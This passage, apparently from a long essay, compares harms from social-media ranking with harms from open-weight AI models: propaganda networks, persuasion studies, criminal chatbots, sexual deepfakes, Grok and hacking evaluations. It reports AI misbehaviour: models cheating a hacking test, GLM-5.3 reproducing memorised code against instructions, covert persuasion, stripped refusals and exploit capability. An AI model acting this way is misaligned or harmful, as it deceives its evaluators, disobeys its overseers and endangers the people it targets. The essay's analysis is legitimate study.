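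The penalties sometimes didn't work. Facebook could cut a harmful post's score by 50 to 90%, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the leaks. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. A post with that score would still go to the top of the feed after a 50% cut.

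### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that people had used Facebook to spread hatred in a country where, "for most users, Facebook is the Internet". The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective. Facebook commissioned a review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which concluded later that year that the company had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed.

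Reuters found that in early 2015, only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook could read Burmese. Facebook did not ban senior Myanmar military officers and military-linked pages until August 2018, when the accounts and pages it removed had nearly 12 million followers.

Myanmar is the gravest case against any social media platform. Its link to Facebook is more certain than its link to ranking, though people often cite it as evidence against ranking algorithms. The points for "meaningful social interactions" can't have contributed to the attacks of August 2017, because Facebook only started using the points the following January. Facebook already ranked posts by engagement before then, which may well have spread the hatred further, but neither inquiry measured by how much. The army's pages also had millions of followers, who would have seen many of the same posts in a newest-first feed.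 Myanmar is strong evidence of what can happen when a company reaches most of a country's internet users and hardly moderates what they post.

### Experiments on feeds

Researchers can test ranking more directly by giving some people a ranked feed and others a chronological one. In the largest such experiment, run during the 2020 American election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move a random share of more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These people spent less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil ones. Their political attitudes and level of polarisation did not measurably change.

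This 2023 result, which supporters took as clearing the platforms of blame, has two weaknesses. First, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election, and estimated that these cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that showed less misinformation than usual. Second, it tested only what happens when people leave a ranked feed, often after years of using one.

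Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both directions. They paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random, and 4,965 people finished. X was not involved. Among those who had started out on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one produced these changes:

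- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably.

X users who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change their views, which matches what Guess and colleagues found on Facebook. This seems to be because X's algorithm had shown people conservative activists' accounts, which some users followed and kept following after the algorithm was turned off. If so, an experiment that only switches ranking off will miss most of ranking's effect.

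The result needs some caution because it rests on about 1,200 people who had chosen to leave X's default feed and may not resemble other users. The margins of error are also wide, and the first figure could be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side. A change of opinion isn't a harm in itself, since people may change their minds for good reasons. This shift is worrying mainly because nobody on X had asked for it and because a platform's owner could produce one deliberately.

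Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm picked for several hundred users with the ones they would have seen in chronological order. Of the political posts the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked, which undermines a common defence of ranking, that it only gives people what they want.

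Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 campaign. It used a language model to recognise posts expressing contempt for democracy or for political opponents, and moved them up some volunteers' feeds and down others'. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a scale of 100, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. Piccardi's team compared this shift with roughly three years of ordinary change in American opinion, but whether it lasts is unknown.

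In all the experiments, ranking changed what people saw, and on Twitter and X it usually showed them more anger and conflict. Its effects on what people thought were small or absent, and differed by platform. But small effects could still matter when a platform applies them to hundreds of millions of people for years. Narayanan adds that experiments of this kind can't detect harm to a whole society. If ranking makes politicians ruder, that affects users in the chronological group too, so comparing the groups won't reveal the harm.

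### Mental health

Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) studied Facebook's effect on students' mental health. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so the researchers could compare students' answers to a national health survey before and after it reached each college. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they estimated was about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Students also became more likely to say that poor mental health had affected their studies. The evidence suggested that Facebook did this harm by leading students to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

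This is some of the best evidence that a social media platform harmed its users, but Facebook had no ranked feed at the time. Students visited each other's profiles, and the company launched News Feed in September 2006, after the college rollout was over. So the study shows that a platform can do harm without a ranking algorithm, but it can't show what ranking added later. Gauthier and colleagues did measure wellbeing and found that neither switch had a significant effect on it, though their study lasted only seven weeks and its participants were adults, while most of the public worry is about teenagers.

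American juries have since judged the companies more harshly. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their apps and harmed a young woman who started using them as a child. It awarded her $6 million in total. In the same week a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about misleading the public over children's safety on its platforms. Both companies rejected the findings against them.

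Neither verdict settles the scientific dispute. The Los Angeles jurors had to decide whether the apps' design had probably contributed to one person's illness, and they considered endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications as well as recommendations. The New Mexico case was largely about adults who used Meta's platforms to reach children. But the verdicts show that juries can hold a company liable for how it designed a product, even when nobody can say how much each feature contributed.

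### Harm by the owner and harm by outsiders

Some of this harm came from the owner's decisions. Facebook chose to give each comment 30 points and kept the downstream boost when its staff wanted to remove it. Other harm came from outsiders who exploited the feed, above all Myanmar's army. The two causes often combined, because the owner's point system showed everybody else what would spread. Political parties learned to attack, and people gaming the system posted comments that were just a full stop.

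Harm from Facebook's own decisions supports the advocates of open release, who say that keeping a system under company control doesn't make it safe. Myanmar fits their argument less well. Outsiders there used a powerful tool that Facebook had barely guarded, and Facebook eventually banned them, though far too late. A developer that has released a model's weights can't ban someone who is running a downloaded copy at home.

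### What a person with downloaded weights would have

Facebook had nearly three billion users in 2021, and they spent most of their time there in News Feed, so a change to its ranking formula could make or ruin a publisher. In the first half of 2018, after Facebook introduced the new points, traffic fell by 46% at the right-wing site Breitbart and by 53% at the local news site Topix. Later Meta decided to show people less news. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that reactions to posts from 40 news organisations fell by 78% over that period, while reactions to 21 other pages rose. Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't get an audience with them. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that getting disinformation into people's feeds costs far more than creating it, and that generative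 AI doesn't make this cheaper.

People saw ranked feeds without seeking them out. X's ranked feed was the default, and 76% of the sample that Gauthier and colleagues recruited were using it, although the alternative was one tap away. By contrast, a person running a language model privately has to find each victim.

**Revenue from engagement.** Nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion in revenue in 2020 came from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. For years its filings warned investors that it could lose money if users became less engaged, as Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin note in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. One employee wrote that use of Facebook dropped immediately wherever the company turned ranking off. Releasing model weights doesn't create this motive, but some of the people who download them already have it. A start-up that builds a companion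 chatbot on an open model and charges by the month has good reason to keep lonely customers talking. It can optimize for engagement as the platforms did, though on a smaller scale. A company with a closed model can do the same.

Facebook had only two Burmese-speaking reviewers, which was far too few, but they could at least see the posts, whereas nobody moderates how a person uses downloaded model weights.

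Facebook told the news site Mashable in 2017 that its ranking counted emoji reactions "a little more than likes", when it counted them five times as much. Outsiders learned the truth only because an employee leaked it. Private use of a model is even harder to expose, since there may be no employees to leak it, no records and no regulators asking questions. Publishing a system doesn't always make it easy to understand. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, says that earlier versions of X's code openly showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts. In the newer version, a transformer selects posts, and any such preference would be much harder to find.

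Someone with downloaded weights lacks Facebook's reach and default audience, and usually its advertising revenue, but operates with even less moderation and more secrecy. Reach seems to matter most for harm that works by changing what a whole population sees. Harm to a chosen victim doesn't depend on reach, because a fraudster needs only one person to pay and a hacker needs only one way into a system.

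X has published its ranker under a free licence, so anyone may copy the code, train the model and run it. They still can't do to X's users what X can, because they don't have the users, the posts or the records of what people clicked. A malicious actor could study the code to learn how to push spam up the feed, which is the reason Facebook gave for keeping its own formula secret, but most of the power stays with the company. With a language model, far more of the power is in the weights, so GLM-5.3 finds security flaws just as well running on a stranger's server as on Z.ai's.

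## Harms that need little capability: propaganda, fraud and sexual imagery

Malicious actors mostly don't need a frontier model to write propaganda, run scams or make sexual images of real people, so withholding a new one does little to prevent these harms. Text models from 2024 and image models from 2022 are good enough, and nobody can recall them. Advocates of open release are therefore right that these harms don't depend on frontier capability, but open release still played a large part in the harm from sexual imagery.

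### A forecast of daily attacks

Johnson, Sear and Illari (2023), in *Controlling bad-actor-AI activity at scale across online battlefields*, forecast that extremists and propagandists would be using AI almost daily by early 2024, in time for elections in more than 50 countries. They had no records of AI misuse to work from, so they borrowed a pattern from other conflicts, in which attackers get faster with practice:

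length of the nth gap between attacks = first gap × n⁻ᵇ

The larger b is, the faster the attackers learn. The first gap was about 100 days, roughly the time between ChatGPT's launch and the next wave of chatbots. If b were 2, the tenth gap would last one day, and all ten together would take about five months. According to GW Today's *Malicious AI Activity Likely to Escalate into Daily Occurrence in 2024* (2024), the researchers used attacks on American financial markets in 2008 and Chinese cyberattacks in 2013 to estimate the pace. When a journal published the paper in January 2024, the forecast date had moved to the middle of that year.

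Johnson and colleagues also predicted that people would mostly use basic models, at the level of GPT-2, because these could run non-stop on a laptop, could already imitate the posts of online communities, and lacked the filters on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

If the forecast meant only that somebody would misuse AI every day, it came true early. From September 2023, DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website posing as an American news outlet, used a language model to rewrite its articles. It published 22,889 articles between April and November of that year, an average of more than 90 a day. But the alarm was about propaganda changing people's minds, and daily use isn't evidence that it did. DC Weekly's operators also used something more advanced than a basic model. A note left in one article credited OpenAI's GPT-3, a closed model with the kind of filter that was meant to deter them.

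### From GPT-3 to a private Llama

DC Weekly is unusually good evidence because it was a working propaganda site that switched to AI on a known date, 20 September 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared its articles before and after the switch. Before, the site copied stories almost word for word from outlets such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Afterwards, it used GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media, with instructions to be cynical about NATO and the American government. Daily output rose to 2.4 times the level of the site's busier earlier period, and the articles covered a wider range of topics. Readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, so AI may not account for all of the extra output.

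The most damaging stories were made up. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated a false claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten news mainly served to make the site look like a real newspaper.

The security company Recorded Future (2024) names DC Weekly's reported owner as John Mark Dougan, an American citizen. Dougan lives in Moscow and very likely runs a larger network called CopyCop with support from Russian military intelligence, according to the company's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). CopyCop set up more than 300 fake websites in the first nine months of 2025. Recorded Future thinks that by then the network had probably moved to open weights and was running an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on its own servers, which Russian military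 intelligence reportedly helped to fund. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly good. Dougan had spoken publicly about an uncensored Llama and had shown French television a script that started Ollama, a program that runs models locally. One article also contained a stray message from the model giving a training cutoff close to Llama 3's.

A model of that size can run on a laptop, so Johnson's group was right about the hardware, but Llama 3 writes far better than GPT-2. The move also fits Joshua Saxe's argument that attackers want to escape a provider's logs. Dougan himself complained that Western models were too biased to promote Russian news.

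Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and Recorded Future suggests that this is why CopyCop kept publishing articles with the model's notes to its operator still attached. But similar notes had appeared in text GPT-3 generated for DC Weekly, so careless editing may be as much to blame. A stronger open model might make fewer of these mistakes, but that is a small gain for an operation that already fills hundreds of websites.

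Other governments still use closed models. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives were trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and that some legitimate outlets had published their work. OpenAI could close these accounts, but nobody can cut CopyCop off from its private copy of Llama. Closed models give some protection against propaganda, but withholding the next model's weights would not restore that protection, because Llama 3's weights are already public.

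### How persuasive is a small model?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models that tried to change their minds. They measured participants' agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains from scale were slow, with ten times as much training computation adding about 1.6 points.

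Extra training aimed at persuasion could do more than that. In the most effective method, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would shift the person's opinion most. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to about 9, level with or slightly above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

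The second model, which did the choosing, was itself a version of GPT-4o, so this result doesn't show that a laptop now matches a frontier model. Someone who wanted to do the same thing privately would have to train an open model to choose, which would take tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions had been measured. A state could manage that, but a lone propagandist probably couldn't, at least until somebody published the finished system. Even without the extra training, the small model shifted people's opinions by 6 points.

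The strongest closed models are now more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points on average, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

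The advantage seems to come from speed. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to the length and pace of a debater's, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. All the models in these contests were closed, but a small open model can also produce claims much faster than a person types, so it may have much of the same advantage.

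Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. A propagandist would therefore have to reach people repeatedly, or shortly before they vote.

### Why reaching people is the hard part

All the people in these experiments were paid to sit down and talk. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They paid 3,160 American voters to use an assistant for everyday tasks. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, and Claude Sonnet 5. For eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version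 and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which could easily have been chance. However, a broader measure of opinion showed a small effect.

Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The researchers had chosen basic income because it touches on jobs and money, and partway through they added news stories and suggested questions to prompt such conversations. Even so, 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the topic. Even those who heard the argument moved only about a fifth as much as people in the open conversation, probably because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained discussion. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

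This is reassuring about covert persuasion by a chatbot's owner, and more so about someone who downloads a model, since that person starts with no users. But the experiment tested only one change to the chatbot's instructions, and a company could train a model to persuade or push harder. A ranked feed did shift some opinions in the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, and it has the advantage that it can show a subject to people who never asked about it.

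A rough formula shows why reach matters so much:

average shift in opinion = share of people reached × shift among those reached

A propagandist can gain far more from a larger audience than from a better model. Suppose one voter in 1,000 is drawn into a conversation with a small open model that moves each of them by 9 points. This shifts the electorate by 0.009 points on average. A better model that moves each of them by 12 points would raise the shift to 0.012 points, while reaching one voter in 100 with the small model would raise it to 0.09.

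Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (June 2024) found that hardly anyone was spreading CopyCop's new AI-written articles on social media. Of 35 American-themed sites that CopyCop registered in January 2025, only six had carried its original stories or been mentioned on social media when Recorded Future checked. CopyCop's invented scandals did spread, often widely, because pro-Russian influencers with existing followings shared them.

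The 2024 elections also went better than many people had feared. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case in a database of AI use in that year's elections. Half weren't meant to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used an AI copy of his voice to talk to voters. They estimated that somebody could have made something similar to each of the deceptive cases without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. They argue that false stories mostly reach people who already want to believe them, so additional stories compete for the same attention.

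Their evidence is better for fake pictures and recordings than for text. A few hundred dollars is cheap for one video but expensive for 90 articles a day, and a list of known deepfakes will miss most of what a network like CopyCop publishes. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) also disputes that quality, cost and distribution explain why deepfakes did so little. It argues that consultants and influencers made their use of AI obvious or flattering to avoid lawsuits and reputational damage, and that social context determines what catches on. If so, a better model would still not remove the main obstacle.

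The record from 2024 may already be out of date. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) cites a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. The project identified 220 AI-generated adverts worth more than $137 million in the 2026 American campaign, compared with $50,000 worth in the 2024 cycle. Political campaigns can overcome the problem of distribution by paying for adverts.

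Propagandists may also be able to spread their claims through other people's chatbots. Shortly before the same election, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Dougan has said openly that he wants to feed Russian claims into Western models. Keeping weights secret does not protect against this, because whoever made the video needed no special access to Google's or Microsoft's models.

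### Fraud and the criminal chatbots

In March 2023, just after LLaMA's weights leaked, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that they knew of no documented malicious use of such a model, apart from one research study. They added that people should rethink the risk if no reports appeared over the next few months.

In July, the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot that would write scam emails without refusing and was for sale on a hacking forum. Its seller said it was based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 with 6 billion weights. The seller closed it within weeks, after journalists began to investigate, but others reused the name. Cato Networks, another security company, extracted details of the underlying models from two later versions. Google investigated a rival named Xanthorox, whose seller advertised it as a private, purpose-built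 system.

| Service | Appeared | What it ran on | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | 2023 | GPT-J, according to the seller | Open |
| WormGPT, sold by "xzin0vich" | 2024 | Mixtral, from the French company Mistral | Open |
| WormGPT, sold by "keanu" | 2025 | Grok, through xAI's API | Closed |
| Xanthorox | 2025 | Several commercial products, including Google's Gemini | Closed |

The closed versions are mostly instructions that bypass the model's refusals, resold at a profit. xAI or Google can still see the requests and cut off the account, even if customers think they are buying privacy. When a service runs on Mixtral, only the seller can see requests and cut off customers. Nobody has a reliable count of how much criminals use each kind, and some of these services may be scams on other criminals. The cases do show that fraudsters have bought both kinds, and that none of them had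 to wait for a frontier model with public weights.

A better model may not improve phishing emails themselves much. In a 2024 experiment on 101 people, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues found that 54% clicked the link in phishing emails written automatically by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Emails by human experts did equally well, while ordinary spam had a click rate of 12%. Open models have since passed both of those closed models.

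Writing was never the main difficulty for scammers. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a well-known argument that scammers make their first messages unconvincing on purpose. Sensible people ignore them, so the few who answer are likely to pay, and the scammer wastes no time on the rest. This reasoning assumes that each conversation takes up the scammer's time. A chatbot can keep hundreds of conversations going for very little money, so a scammer can use a more convincing opening even if more people drop out later. Narayanan and Kapoor thought personalised conversation was probably the biggest danger from language models, for both fraud and disinformation. A small open model can hold such a conversation, although the scammer still needs a bank account that will accept the money.

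Data on losses from AI-enabled fraud are poor. The FBI's complaint centre recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, of which about $893 million, or roughly 4%, came from complaints that mentioned AI. Victims often don't know whether they were dealing with AI, and those who mention it may be wrong about how much it mattered, so the true share could be well above or below this. The $893 million figure also doesn't separate open models from closed ones, or text from cloned voices and faces. The best-known case, which didn't require a language model, was in early 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the company's finance chief and other colleagues.

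### Sexual images and the model nobody could recall

Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from open models in the case of fake sexual pictures of real people. Before open image models, making a convincing fake took editing skill, or money to hire someone who had it, so most victims were celebrities. With an open model and a few photographs, a schoolboy could make one of a classmate. The main companies selling closed image generators blocked nudity, so open models were the obvious choice.

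Defences that work against propaganda do little against fake sexual images. A political fake loses much of its power once people know it is false, but a sexual image humiliates its victim even when everyone knows it is fake. The person who made it doesn't need a large audience either, since one group chat is enough, and a blackmailer need only show the picture to the victim.

The models involved are old and small. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in October 2022, has about a billion weights and runs on an ordinary gaming computer. The next version, released a month later, was trained on far less sexual material. Many users disliked the results and stayed with 1.5. In August 2024 the company that had published 1.5 removed it from Hugging Face, but other people uploaded their own copies.

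Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable add-ons and variants of models like this one, made to produce images of particular people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded these nearly 15 million times. Making one took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a home computer. Others have used open models to build websites that remove the clothes from any picture a visitor uploads, so the visitor needs no skill. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in 2024 and said people had visited them 200 million times in six months. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said somebody had made intimate images of them without their consent.

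Images of child abuse have followed the same path. Photorealistic computer-generated ones were still rare on the forums that Thiel and colleagues studied in 2023. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, identified 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The American clearing house for reports of child abuse material received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, but most came from Amazon, which had been checking data it collected to train its models. Those reports largely concern old images in that data, not new ones made with AI.

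Although this harm needed very little capability, publishing the weights made it much worse. The developers of Stable Diffusion could probably have delayed it by keeping the model closed or filtering its training data from the start, though other developers might have released something similar. Withholding a frontier language model in 2026 does nothing to reduce it. The Stable Diffusion release looked modest in 2022 but proved harmful and permanent, so this case counts against openness, although people sometimes argue for openness on the grounds that harm doesn't depend on frontier capability.

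### Grok

However, the largest known burst of such images came from a closed system. In late December 2025, users of X discovered they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, to put her in a bikini or something more revealing. Grok posted the result publicly, often directly below the original picture.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualised, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group was already in dispute with Elon Musk, whose company X sued it in 2023. But *The New York Times* used a narrower definition for its own estimate and found 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

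People had been altering photographs in this way with downloaded models for three years. X made it easier and gave the results an audience. The photographs were already on the platform, users could call the tool by replying to a post, and the victim's own followers could see the result. The same advantages made ranking algorithms powerful, and a person running Stable Diffusion at home has none of them. xAI also had the control over its model that advocates of withholding weights want developers to keep, but it made little use of that control for about two weeks.

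On 9 January 2026 X restricted image generation on the platform to paying customers, and five days later it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Reporters still found ways round the new limits. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations. The European Commission opened one later that month. Governments had a service to block and a company to investigate, but nobody can block the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on people's home computers.

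## Harms that grow with capability: cyberattacks and biological weapons

Hacking depends on a model's ability far more than fraud or fake images do. A chatbot from 2024 writes phishing emails that fool half their readers, so a better model can't improve on them much. But turning a flaw in a web browser into a working attack takes skill that the best open-weight models lacked until the summer of 2026. The comparison with social media is weakest here, because no ranking algorithm could produce such an attack.

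A small improvement in a model can matter a great deal when a task has many steps. If every step is equally hard and the model gets only one try at each:

chance of finishing = (chance of completing one step)^(number of steps)

A model that completes each step of a 32-step attack 93% of the time finishes about 10% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes 72%. This is only a rough guide, because real steps vary in difficulty and models can often try again, but it shows how models can go from rarely completing an attack to usually completing it within one or two releases.

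Making a biological weapon also takes many steps. Most of them happen in a laboratory, though, where a language model can advise but can't do the work.

### Finding a flaw and building an attack

A flaw is a mistake in a program, often one that makes it crash. A crash alone is of little use to a criminal. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper behind the test that OpenAI's models later tried to cheat on, describes exploiting a flaw as a separate and harder task than finding one. The attacker starts from a small error, gradually gains more control over the program, and then does real damage, such as reading private files. Modern software has protections meant to stop this at several stages.

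Benchmarks for hacking measure different parts of this process:

| Test | The model's task | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in software | Share of flaws found |
| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | Share of 285 puzzles solved |
| ExploitBench | Build the strongest attack it can from a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages | Share of 16 signs of growing control, across 41 flaws |
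| The Last Ones | Break through a simulated company network of about 20 machines | Steps completed, out of 32 |
| CyScenarioBench | Plan and carry out attacks with several stages | Scenarios completed, out of 13 |

ExploitBench gives a model credit for reaching the faulty code or crashing the program, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the attacks worked. A model can score fairly well without ever achieving the most important result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like on the target.

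### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability was on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, while the closed models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 38.1% and 40.7%, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the puzzles in CTF-Archive, compared with 70.5% for GPT-5.5.

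CAISI tested the American models with their outside filters switched off to measure ability alone, and it tested safeguards separately. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused to work on ten exploit-building tasks that stated no such purpose, and attackers can leave their purpose out.

Kimi K3 did somewhat better a few weeks later, scoring 32% on ExploitBench against 24% for GLM-5.2. The British and American institutes tested it together before Moonshot published the weights, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20.

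K3 did better at moving through a network. On The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had done that before, and the best of them finished in six or seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once somebody had got it inside. They also warned that the simulation had no defenders, didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a route that its designers had deliberately put there.

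In July 2026, the best open-weight model was a useful assistant for attacking weak networks, but it could not do the hardest part of attacking well-protected software.

### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 narrowed that gap within a month. According to Axios, Z.ai trained it specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own results, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), GLM-5.3 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, and 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0%. Z.ai conceded that its model was better at finding flaws than at deeper exploitation, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

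Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body with no model to sell, ran ExploitBench itself. Its first result was badly wrong. GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, below GLM-5.2, because on 32 of the 41 tasks it never submitted anything for marking. The institute changed three settings that affected how the model received its own earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) gives the results after the correction:

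| Model | Average score out of 16 | Reached the top level | Reached the middle level or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 of 41 flaws | 31 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 of 41 | 19 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 of 41 | 5 of 41 |

GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution in seven of its eight top-level results. This is the clearest evidence of a threshold, since the two GLM models share a base model and came out ten weeks apart. The table may slightly understate Opus 4.8's ability because the institute did not retest it with the new settings, but CAISI's 38.1% equals only 6.1 points. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points, counting the best of three attempts at each flaw.

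A tester who had stopped after the failed first run would have reported that GLM-5.3 was harmless. Attackers can adjust their tools until the model performs well, so a low score on a pre-release test is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in finding GLM-5.3 dangerous, but its results roughly agree with the others. Donweb's article *GLM-5.3*, on Anthropic's warning, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Both rates are far below the 20 of 41 flaws that the best closed models managed in the Kimi K3 evaluation. The tests presumably differed in their goals or conditions, so only comparisons within each test are informative. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors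 can do, but accepted that it can also help defenders.

### How far the tests reflect real attacks

ExploitBench is easier than a real attack in two ways. It runs V8 alone, whereas a browser also confines web pages in a protected area called a sandbox, which limits the damage if an attacker takes over V8. The flaws are also public, so a model's training data may have included descriptions of them.

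The second problem is that models can remember the original code of the programs they are tested on. Irregular, a security company, planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Sometimes the remembered code gave the model its first clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. When the researchers forbade the model to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so this doesn't necessarily distort comparisons between open and closed models. But it does make both look better at finding flaws in unfamiliar software than they are.

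Memory helps a model less in a simulated network. On CyScenarioBench, GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once and refused none. Irregular called this its strongest result for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen similar progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model released in December 2025.

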